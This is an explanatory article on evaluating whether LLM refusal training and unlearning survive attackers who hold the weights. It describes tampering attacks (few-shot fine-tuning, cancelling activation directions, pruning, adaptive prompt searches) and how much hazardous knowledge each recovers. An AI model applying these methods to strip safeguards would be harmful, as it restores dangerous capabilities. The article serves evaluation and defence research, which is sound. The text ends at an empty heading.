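# Testing Whether AI Safeguards and Unlearning Survive an Attacker Who Holds the Model's Weights

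## What the safeguards are and what weight access allows

Developers of large language models usually change a model before release to make it less useful for causing harm. They may train it to refuse harmful requests or try to remove hazardous knowledge. These changes, called *safeguards*, are made to the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can therefore try to undo the safeguards. Testing a safeguard against such an attacker involves using the methods the attacker would have and measuring how much of the harmful ability returns.

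The matter is most urgent for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change.

### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is a stack of layers that do simple arithmetic. The *weights* are the numbers stored in those layers, often many billions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it answers a particular prompt. Each layer takes the activations of the layer below, combines them with its own weights and passes the result up. A download contains only the weights, because activations exist only while the model runs. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can read and alter both.

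*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. At each step, the training program computes a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. All the safeguards described below are made by fine-tuning, and the simplest way to attack them is to fine-tune the model again.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. They freeze each original weight matrix $W_0$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product they add to it:

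$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ very small. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, the two thin matrices together hold about 98,000. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the results matched or beat full fine-tuning on their tasks. After training, the user can add $BA$ to the original weights, which leaves an ordinary model of the original size. The method therefore reduces the resources needed to adapt a model to a new job or to strip a safeguard from it.

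### Training a model to refuse

*Safety fine-tuning* teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. One widely used method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The older approach trained a separate reward model on human preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. DPO skips both stages, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and trains on the preferences themselves. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and the loss is

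$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer sets. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the same ratio in the frozen copy.

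In safety training, the preferred answer is a refusal. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of this kind in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They had GPT-4 write questions from documents on hazardous biology and cybersecurity. For each question, the preferred answer was one of 80 stock refusals and the rejected answer was the correct one. For harmless questions, they reversed the pair. This training makes a refusal more probable than the correct answer to a hazardous question, but the facts behind that answer can stay in the weights.

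### Training a model to forget

*Unlearning* is further training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. It needs a *forget set*, the data the model should forget, and usually a *retain set*, the data whose knowledge it should keep. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal outcome as a model that behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would produce exactly that model, but few developers could afford it, so practical methods approximate the result by modifying the existing model.

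An early approximation, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards and raises the loss on the forget set. The trouble is that this loss has no ceiling. The training keeps pushing hard on text that the model has already stopped predicting, and in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its output became gibberish. Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is DPO with the preferred answer left out. Write $\rho$ for the probability that the model in training gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the frozen copy gives to it. The loss is then

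$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log(1 + \rho^{\beta})\right]$$

Minimising this loss lowers the probability of each answer in the forget set. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that nobody has to specify what the model should answer instead.

Differentiating the loss shows that each NPO step is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when the two models agree. With $\beta = 1$, it shrinks to 0.02 once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value. Training therefore nearly stops on answers that are already suppressed, which makes NPO more stable than gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. They reported reasonable results when forgetting half of the data,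 while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, acts on activations instead of answers. The developer picks one layer and draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays fixed throughout. Writing $h(t)$ for the layer's activations at a word-piece $t$, the loss (averaged over the text) is

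$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2$$

On hazardous text, the first term pushes the activations towards a point far out along the random direction, at a distance set by the constant $c$. On harmless text, the second term keeps them close to the original model's activations, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Li and colleagues found that updating the chosen layer and the two below it was enough. Later layers can make little use of the oversized activations, which *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes as "junk", and the model becomes incoherent on the hazardous subject.

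Refusal training is meant to stop a model from saying something, while unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. Removing the knowledge is much stronger protection, because a user who talks the model out of refusing still can't extract what it doesn't know. But neither unlearning loss measures knowledge. NPO lowers the probability of certain answers, much as DPO does, and RMU disturbs the activations at one layer. Only a test can show whether the facts are gone from the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of removal. At the shallowest, the model merely stops producing the information. At the next, its internal representation of the information is weaker. At the deepest, "true forgetting", the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and the paper credits none of the methods it reviews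 with achieving this.

### Who holds the weights

A *white-box attacker* can read and change the model's weights and internal activations. They can fine-tune the model on any data, inspect what each layer computes, cancel part of the activations while the model runs, or delete the weights that seem to carry the safeguard. Attacks that change weights or activations are *tampering attacks*. The developer can't see what the attacker does, filter their requests, or close their account, so the attacker loses only time and computing when an attempt fails.

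When Li and colleagues proposed RMU, they presented unlearning chiefly as a step that the provider of a closed model takes before serving it to customers, who send prompts and receive text but do not have the weights. The white-box standard is therefore stricter than RMU's original purpose required, but it is the right standard for a developer who plans to publish the weights.

Every user of an open-weight model has full white-box access, as does a thief who copies a closed model's weights from its developer's servers. A customer of a fine-tuning service has only partial access. The customer supplies the data that the provider uses to change the weights, but cannot inspect activations or edit weights directly, and the provider can screen both the data and the resulting model.

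The user of an open-weight model is the easiest of these attackers to document. In May 2026, Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 models whose refusals someone had removed with one kind of weight editing, up from about 600 in 2024. The figures come from *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. They exclude models altered in other ways, and because they count listings, they don't show how many people use these models or for what. The report mentions some legitimate uses, such as simulating terrorist attacks for law enforcement. Even so, the figures show that people outside research laboratories routinely tamper with safeguards.

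The most capable open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that they had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. It based the estimate on its Capabilities Index, an aggregate measure of model capability, on which the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag can be longer in particular fields. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives 4 to 7 months. If lags of this size persist, a hazardous ability that first appears in a closed model will probably reach downloadable models within a year, and their developers will then have to rely on whatever protection is in the weights.

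### How testers keep score

The standard measure of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released together with RMU. Its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity have four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions (the preprint had 4,157), with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

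The public WMDP questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, because publishing more directly hazardous questions would be dangerous. Li and colleagues checked this proxy against 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. A low WMDP score is therefore decent evidence that a model cannot readily supply hazardous facts. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, since a model may know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

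An unlearning method can remove hazardous knowledge by ruining the whole model, so testers also report general ability. They usually measure it with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects, again with a chance level of 25%. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question. Li and colleagues used RMU to reduce the biology score of the 34-billion-parameter model Yi-34B from 75.3% to 30.7%, while its MMLU score fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. The damage can be uneven, though. On Zephyr-7B, a smaller open-weight chat model, RMU also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security that the developers had wanted to keep.

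These measures date from 2024 or earlier and are still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its unlearning method with RMU and NPO on WMDP and MMLU.

Łucki and colleagues compared RMU, NPO and DPO refusal training on Zephyr-7B. To detect knowledge that a refusal might hide, they ignored the model's written response and took as its answer whichever of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability.

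| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 58.1 |
| After RMU | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| After NPO | 29.5 | 52.1 |
| After DPO refusal training | 27.9 | 49.7 |

The model that had only learned to refuse had the lowest biology score. So even with the precaution about letters, a tester cannot tell from a WMDP score near chance whether a model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

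Multiple-choice questions also leave open how much help a model gives when someone asks for it in plain words. For that, testers can use StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, such as illegal goods, violence and disinformation. A second language model grades each response, marking whether it is a refusal (1 or 0) and rating how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion:

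$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no usable content. Souly and colleagues designed the scale this way because many earlier graders counted anything short of an explicit refusal as a success. Compared with human ratings on the same 0-to-1 scale, a simple search for refusal phrases overrated responses by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT rubric overrated them by 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of grader can change a study's conclusion, and that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two datasets. The requests are deliberately ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score shows compliance but does not measure rare or dangerous knowledge.

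To express how far an attack on an unlearned model succeeded, testers can compute the *recovered fraction*, the share of the lost accuracy that the attack restores:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{\text{accuracy after attack} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy after unlearning}}$$

A recovered fraction of 0 means the attack restored nothing, and 1 means it returned the model to its original score. When Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU model on five examples from the forget set, its biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%. The recovered fraction is (62.4 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or 0.94. The attacked model scored 58.0% on MMLU, so it lost almost no general ability. The fraction can also slightly exceed 1. An attack on the same model's activations raised its biology score to 64.7%, a fraction of 1.01, which is best read as full recovery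 plus noise.

The fraction puts models with different starting scores on one scale, but small errors in the scores change it more when the model had little knowledge to remove. Li and colleagues reported that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, a drop of 15.8 points. An error of one percentage point in the score after the attack would change the fraction by 0.06, about twice as much as in the biology example. Łucki and colleagues found their cybersecurity results more volatile for this reason and based their main comparison on biology.

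## Why tests with prompts alone overstate robustness

A *black-box test* sends prompts to a model and reads its outputs. Most evaluations of language-model risks work this way, according to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The paper notes that Meta was not reported to have tried tampering attacks before it released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

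When the attacker holds the weights, a black-box test errs in one direction: it makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

### A failed attack gives only a lower bound

If a tester tries a hundred prompts and the model answers none of them, the tester knows that those hundred prompts failed. Another prompt might succeed. Write $h(a)$ for the harm that attack $a$ brings out, for instance the model's accuracy on hazardous questions. Let $T$ be the prompts the tester tried, $P$ all possible prompts, and $W$ everything a weight holder can do, which includes sending any prompt to the unaltered model. Since $T$ lies inside $P$ and $P$ lies inside $W$,

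$$\max_{a \in T} h(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in P} h(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in W} h(a)$$

A black-box test measures how much harm an attacker can cause using prompts alone. A developer who plans to publish the weights needs to know how much harm an attacker can cause when they can also modify the weights, and the measured harm is only a lower bound on that amount.

Trying more prompts narrows the first gap but can't close it. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 word-pieces than particles in the known universe. *REBEL* (2026), which describes an automated search for prompts that bring back unlearned answers, treats forgetting as robust only if no prompt reliably elicits the answer. No finite number of failed prompts can prove this claim, because an untried prompt could still succeed and refute it.

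The first gap can be wide even between two layouts of the same question. Chat models normally receive text with markers around each turn of the conversation. Łucki and colleagues trained one version of Zephyr-7B to refuse hazardous questions with those markers in place. It scored 28.7% on the WMDP biology questions when the markers were present and 46.8% when they were missing. A tester who used only the standard layout would have judged the safeguard nearly perfect. (They trained their final models on a mixture of both layouts for this reason.)

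The second gap exists because a prompt has to pass through every layer of the model, including those the safeguard changed. An attacker who has the weights can retrain those layers or cancel their effect partway through the computation.

### Outputs don't show whether the knowledge is gone

DPO refusal training and NPO both optimize the model's answers, and a black-box test measures only those answers. A low score shows that the training met its objective, but not whether the model still contains the facts.

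Embedding-corrupted prompts are an extreme case. A small separate classifier looks for hazardous questions and scrambles them before they reach the language model, whose weights are unchanged. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that this method outperforms the others on WMDP, but they decline to call it unlearning. The model retains all its hazardous knowledge, and anyone with the weights could run it without the classifier.

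When Li and colleagues introduced WMDP in March 2024, they wrote that question answering could not establish that information had been fully removed. They therefore also trained linear probes, simple classifiers meant to predict the right answer from the model's activations. On models treated with an earlier form of RMU, the probes did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the method had done more than mask the information.

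A probe needs white-box access, but it only reads activations. If a safeguard has scrambled the activations, they don't retrieve any facts stored in the weights of later layers, so the probe can't detect those facts. To find out whether they remain, a tester has to change something in the model and see whether the answers return.

### What a few training examples restored

In September 2024, Łucki and colleagues attacked versions of Zephyr-7B protected with RMU, NPO and DPO. The original model had scored 64.4% on WMDP biology. They assumed the attacker has the protected model's weights and either the original model or a close equivalent. The table gives the accuracy after each class of attack, with the recovered fraction in brackets.

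| Attack | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | DPO refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | 31.8 (0.06) | 38.6 (0.26) | 48.2 (0.56) |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4 (0.94) | 47.4 (0.51) | 57.3 (0.81) |
| Cancelling directions in the activations | 64.7 (1.01) | 45.1 (0.45) | 50.7 (0.62) |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 (0.70) | 40.4 (0.31) | 50.4 (0.62) |
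| Prompt search adapted to the safeguard | 53.9 (0.70) | 46.0 (0.47) | 49.0 (0.58) |

Five forget-set examples restored less of the lost accuracy for NPO and DPO than the 94% calculated earlier for RMU. The fraction is (47.4 − 29.5) / (64.4 − 29.5) = 51% for NPO and (57.3 − 27.9) / (64.4 − 27.9) = 81% for DPO. The attacked models kept their general ability, each scoring slightly higher on MMLU than before the attack.

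The ranking of the three safeguards depends on the attack. When the tester only reads the intermediate layers, RMU looks the safest and refusal training looks the weakest. Fine-tuning on five examples almost completely undoes RMU and makes it the weakest of the three, so a tester who ran only the first attack would have recommended RMU without finding this weakness.

Five examples from the forget set could conceivably have taught the model something, a possibility discussed in the section "Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge". To reduce that possibility, Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned on the retain set instead, which does not overlap with the forget set. Ten retain-set examples raised accuracy to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for DPO, and lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered fully. Ten texts on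 other subjects can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions about hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

One study concluded that unlearning methods "primarily obscure knowledge rather than eliminate it", which is also the known weakness of refusal training. Its cybersecurity results are noisier but support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised the RMU model's cybersecurity score from 27.7% to 41.7%, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

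NPO held up best, and the researchers saw signs of deeper removal, though it also reduced general ability more than RMU did. Training on 1,000 retain-set examples restored all of the knowledge, so NPO seems to have made it harder to recover without erasing it.

Attacks that cancel directions worked best when the attacker could compare the protected model with the original. Without the original, attacks of this kind still raised the RMU model's accuracy to between 52.5% and 54.6%, recovering well over half of the lost accuracy. A developer who publishes only the protected version therefore gains a little extra protection.

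A tampering attack can also fail because of flaws in the attack itself, so it too gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can recover. When Łucki and colleagues cancelled directions at every layer of the NPO cybersecurity model, its cybersecurity score fell to 23.4%, but its MMLU score also dropped to 25.6%, about the level of guessing. The attack had broken the model, so the low cybersecurity score didn't prove that the knowledge had been removed. Limiting the attack to one layer raised the cybersecurity score to 35.0% and left MMLU at 55.4%.

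*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also found that attacks that change the weights often returned unlearned models to near their original accuracy. It tested methods that, like RMU, misdirect the model's activations. Fine-tuning on a small number of samples from the forget set, or on related material, fully restored the knowledge, but fine-tuning on irrelevant samples did not. The retain examples that worked on RMU in 2024 were biology papers, so they may have been closer to the forgotten subject than the word "unrelated" suggests. It is still unclear how far the training data can be from the forgotten subject and still reverse unlearning.

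*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests why so little training is enough to undo unlearning. Activations vary a great deal along a few principal directions and only slightly along the remaining minor ones. Much of the change that standard RMU makes to activations is along the principal directions, where it is easy to reverse. The paper proposes a variant of RMU that changes activations only along the minor directions.

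### How noise can make a prompt search fail

Li and colleagues attacked their own unlearning method with a gradient-based prompt search, an automated procedure that adds a string to the prompt and repeatedly swaps its word-pieces for others that make the wanted answer more probable. The search needs the weights to compute gradients, but its output is ordinary text that anyone could type. They tried it on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. It succeeded in fewer than 50 steps against the original Yi-34B, but against the unlearned version it had produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end graphics processor. They interpreted this as a sign of resilience.

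The failure has another explanation, which follows from how the search chooses its swaps. Let $e_i$ be the vector that represents the $i$-th word-piece of the prompt, $J$ the loss the search is trying to lower, and $h$ the activations at the layer where RMU acts. The search ranks possible swaps by the gradient

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial e_i}$$

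On hazardous text, RMU has trained the model to produce roughly the same activations, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, whatever the words are. Changing a word therefore hardly changes $h$, so the second factor and the product are both close to zero. The first factor depends on the later layers, which may hold all the relevant facts, but the search gets no usable signal from them and picks its swaps almost at random.

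*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (August 2024) described this mechanism and presented it as a strength of RMU, because it makes the attacker miscalculate and so makes attacks harder. A month later, Łucki and colleagues warned that, through the same mechanism, unlearning that works by adding noise can produce misleadingly good results against a standard prompt search. Noise in the activations disrupts the search whether or not the model still has the knowledge.

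Zephyr-7B still had the knowledge after RMU. RMU had changed three of the model's 32 layers, and cancelling the noise direction in those three layers alone recovered all the lost accuracy. The layers above them had kept what was needed to answer.

An *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence, can work around the noise. Łucki and colleagues changed the search's objective to find text that, placed before a question, would stop the model from detecting the hazard. They tuned the text on six questions, and it raised the RMU model's score on the whole biology set from 29.9% to 53.9%. However, the model still wrote gibberish with some of these strings, and with others it conversed normally but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The score therefore overstates the practical help an attacker would get.

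Adapting the search doesn't guarantee success either. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports tests on another RMU model, which scored 28.0% on WMDP biology, down from 64.5% before unlearning. With an adapted prompt search it scored 27.4%, so a tester who had run only that search would have reported complete removal. Cancelling a direction in the model's activations raised the score to 61.2%, recovering 91% of the lost accuracy.

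### Prompts that recovered "unlearned" knowledge

Much simpler prompts can recover the removed knowledge from some unlearned models. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods with prompts that needed no gradients. These were WMDP biology questions rewritten as conversations or poems, translated, stripped of technical terms, or preceded by irrelevant filler text.

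Filler in a foreign language greatly raised the accuracy of models treated with ELM, a method that trains a model to respond as someone ignorant of the subject would. The ELM version of Zephyr-7B rose from about 30% to 57.3%, recovering roughly three-quarters of the accuracy it had lost relative to the original model's 66.5%. ELM versions of three other models improved by about 18 to 25 points. The filler contained no information about biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. Jang and colleagues leave open why it works, but suggest that it may disrupt the patterns the suppression depends on.

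The other methods' scores barely changed, and Jang and colleagues describe RMU as showing robust knowledge removal. They tested the same published RMU checkpoint of Zephyr-7B that Łucki and colleagues had attacked the year before. It scored between 26% and 34% under every rewording, but had scored 62.4% after fine-tuning on five examples. The two results are compatible, since the prompts measured only how much a casual questioner could extract. A claim about removal has to rest on the fine-tuning result, which measured how much knowledge was in the weights.

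Even the prompt results contained a hint of what RMU was doing. The RMU model answered with one of the four permitted letters on only 37% of questions, and 39% of those answers were right. For the remaining questions, Jang and colleagues took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability and found an accuracy of 25%, which is chance. The overall accuracy of 30% is an average of these two groups. This split is consistent with a model that works fairly normally until something in the question triggers the noise.

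Knowing where the noise begins in the model's activations makes a prompt attack much more effective. Łucki and colleagues first altered the spelling of the questions at regular intervals, which barely changed the RMU model's score. They then used the model's activations to choose where to alter the spelling, and on these questions the RMU model came within 2.2 points of the original model. Both attacks consist of text alone, so a black-box tester could have typed either one, but would have had little chance of finding the second.

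### Tampering results as estimates of prompt attacks

Nobody can try every prompt, so testers need a way to estimate what the untried ones would do. Engineers face a similar problem with buildings, so they design for loads several times greater than they expect. Che and colleagues proposed testing language models in the same way, by subjecting them to attacks stronger than prompts and using the result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt could achieve.

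To see whether the estimate holds, they used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They saved eight checkpoints per method and added one published model, for a total of 65 unlearned models. They ran 11 attacks on each. Five used prompts, including automated searches and a handwritten prompt, and six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, deleting weights or fine-tuning it. Each attack had to use the same prompt or the same change to the model for every question, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge and not answers forced one at a time.

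The original model scored 70% on WMDP biology. The table shows four of the eight methods, each at the checkpoint with the best balance between forgetting and general ability. Representation rerouting turns the model's activations on the unwanted subject away from their original direction. TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks to make the safeguard hard to remove.

| Method | After unlearning (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) |
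|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

The best prompt attack on each of the eight methods added 1 to 14 points, while the best tampering attack added 31 to 47 points for every method except TAR, where it added 8. TAR's resistance means little because the model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 0.12 out of 1 on a benchmark of conversational quality, against 0.78 for the original model. Representation rerouting had the highest overall score for unlearning, but the best tampering attack recovered about 91% of what the method had removed, compared with about 5% for the best prompt attack.

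The fine-tuning attacks were short. Che and colleagues state that all of them used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings also includes runs of up to 50 steps and 400 examples. This discrepancy does not affect their most striking result, which is that a single training step on 64 texts from the retain set raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

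To test whether fine-tuning could estimate how well unknown prompt attacks would work, they compared the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks with the strongest of five prompt attacks on each model. Fine-tuning did as well or better on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a prompt attack that AISI had developed and kept secret from the researchers who built the defences on 60 of the 65.

Milder tampering attacks, such as deleting weights and fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text, recovered less knowledge, but they helped predict how well prompt attacks would work. Their success correlated with that of the prompt attacks, though more weakly with AISI's. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks to predict the success of the worst other prompt attack on a model, and the correlation improved from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Prompt attacks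 added less new information because their results were similar, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. A tester would probably have learned less from adding a sixth prompt attack to five existing ones than from adding one tampering attack.

Fine-tuning, the more conservative test, also took less compute. Che and colleagues put it at 1 to 16 forward passes and as many backward passes, while the gradient-based prompt searches used 2,560 to 25,600 forward passes to develop an attack.

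All 65 models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model, and most are successive checkpoints of the same eight training runs, so 64 out of 65 is weaker evidence than it would be from 65 independent trials. A particular fine-tuning run is also not mathematically guaranteed to outdo the best prompt. Finally, the estimate did not carry over to a different test of biological ability from AISI, because success at tampering on WMDP only weakly predicted the model's score on that test.

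Testing with prompts alone also gave a less cautious estimate for refusal training. In tests on nine variants of the same Llama model, fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight variants trained to refuse, but not on the ninth, whose developer had trained it to comply with everything. However, a commercial attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation was generally at least as strong as the tampering attacks. Fine-tuning results are therefore a reasonable cautious estimate for single prompts, but they may not cover long conversations.

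### When a black-box test is the right one

One could object that these attacks are unfair to RMU, which Li and colleagues designed chiefly for closed models. They mention customers who fine-tune a model through the provider's service, but in their scheme the provider applies unlearning after the fine-tuning and before serving the model. Łucki and colleagues accept that their attacker has more access than RMU was meant to withstand.

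The objection is correct about RMU in that setting. A score of 62.4% after fine-tuning doesn't mean that a customer who can only send prompts will get the same answers. The objection is weaker when applied to the broader claim that unlearning makes a model safe because the knowledge is no longer there. That claim is about the weights, and the case for preferring unlearning to refusal training depends on it. The 53.9% from the adapted prompt search also matters to a closed provider, because a customer could send the text it found. Finding that text required the weights and the original model, which a customer wouldn't have, but once found, it works for anyone who copies it.

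A black-box test is the right main test when the attacker can only send prompts, which requires the provider to keep the weights secure and not let customers fine-tune the protected model. The test should cover the whole service, including any filters on requests and answers, because the attacker must get past those too. A tampering result would overstate the danger in this case, but it is still useful as a warning about prompts that nobody has found yet.

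If a plain prompt brings out hazardous answers in a black-box test of an open-weight model, the safeguard has failed and the tester need not go further. If no prompt does, the tester still has to find out whether the safeguard holds when someone changes the weights.

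## Stating the threat model and choosing the attacks

Someone who holds a model's weights can change them in more ways than anyone could test, so a tester has to describe in writing, before running anything, the attackers the test covers. Security researchers call this description a *threat model*.

The practice of stating a threat model comes from research on image classifiers, where an attacker slightly alters a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) asked anyone proposing a defence to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argued that without this statement, a claim of robustness is often either unfalsifiable or trivially false. For example, claiming that an open-weight model "resists tampering" without specifying any limits on the attacker is trivially false, because an attacker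 with enough data and computing power could teach any model hazardous knowledge.

### What a threat model specifies

For a model with public weights, the threat model has to specify the attacker's goal, access and data, the changes they may make, and the result that counts as success. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the threat models of two published defences, TAR and RepNoise. TAR trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful requests towards random noise in every layer.

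| | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain answers to harmful requests | Recover hazardous knowledge |
| Access | Published weights | Published weights |
| Data in the developers' tests | Up to 10,000 harmful questions with answers | Mostly biology texts, plus three other datasets |
| Permitted changes | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning only, for up to 5,000 steps |
| Success condition | Higher harmfulness score on test questions | WMDP accuracy well above chance |

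Neither threat model covers pruning, which deletes selected weights. If a tester got past one of these defences by pruning, the result would matter to anyone about to publish weights, but it would not refute the developers' claim. Carlini and colleagues, writing about image classifiers, likewise consider an attack outside the stated threat model to be useful research but not a break of the defence.

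The threat model also has to cover what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They allow a developer to keep a value secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it from the system. The random direction in RMU fails both conditions once the weights are public, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and the direction shows up in the model's activations on hazardous text. The threat model should also state whether the attacker has the original model, because some of the attacks by Łucki and colleagues worked better with it.

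### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental tampering, where a developer adapts a model to a harmless task and weakens its refusals as a side effect, from malicious tampering, where weakening them is the aim.

The two cases require different kinds of claim. Qi and colleagues describe the first as an average-case safety problem and the second as a worst-case security problem. To measure average-case safety, a tester can run a sample of typical fine-tuning jobs on the model and report how often the safeguard survives. A worst-case claim covers every attacker in the threat model, so one successful attack refutes it.

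Random sampling is a poor way to test a worst-case claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker searching for it may find it quickly.

An attack can be deliberate even when its training data is harmless. Qi and colleagues largely undid RepNoise by fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, but earlier researchers had designed or selected those examples because they weaken safeguards. The result shows what a deliberate attacker can do with innocent-looking data, and is weaker evidence about what happens when a company fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records.

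A safeguard that survives only ordinary fine-tuning is still useful, and Qi and colleagues count it as progress if its developers state the limit. Developers go wrong when they support a worst-case claim with an average. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and reported the mean result. Twenty of those attacks used the same fine-tuning approach and biology dataset with different settings. Only two used low-rank adaptation, and both got past the defence. If two attacks raised a model's score to 60% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the mean would be 27.5%. That would look like near-complete protection, although an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

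### What a bounded claim looks like

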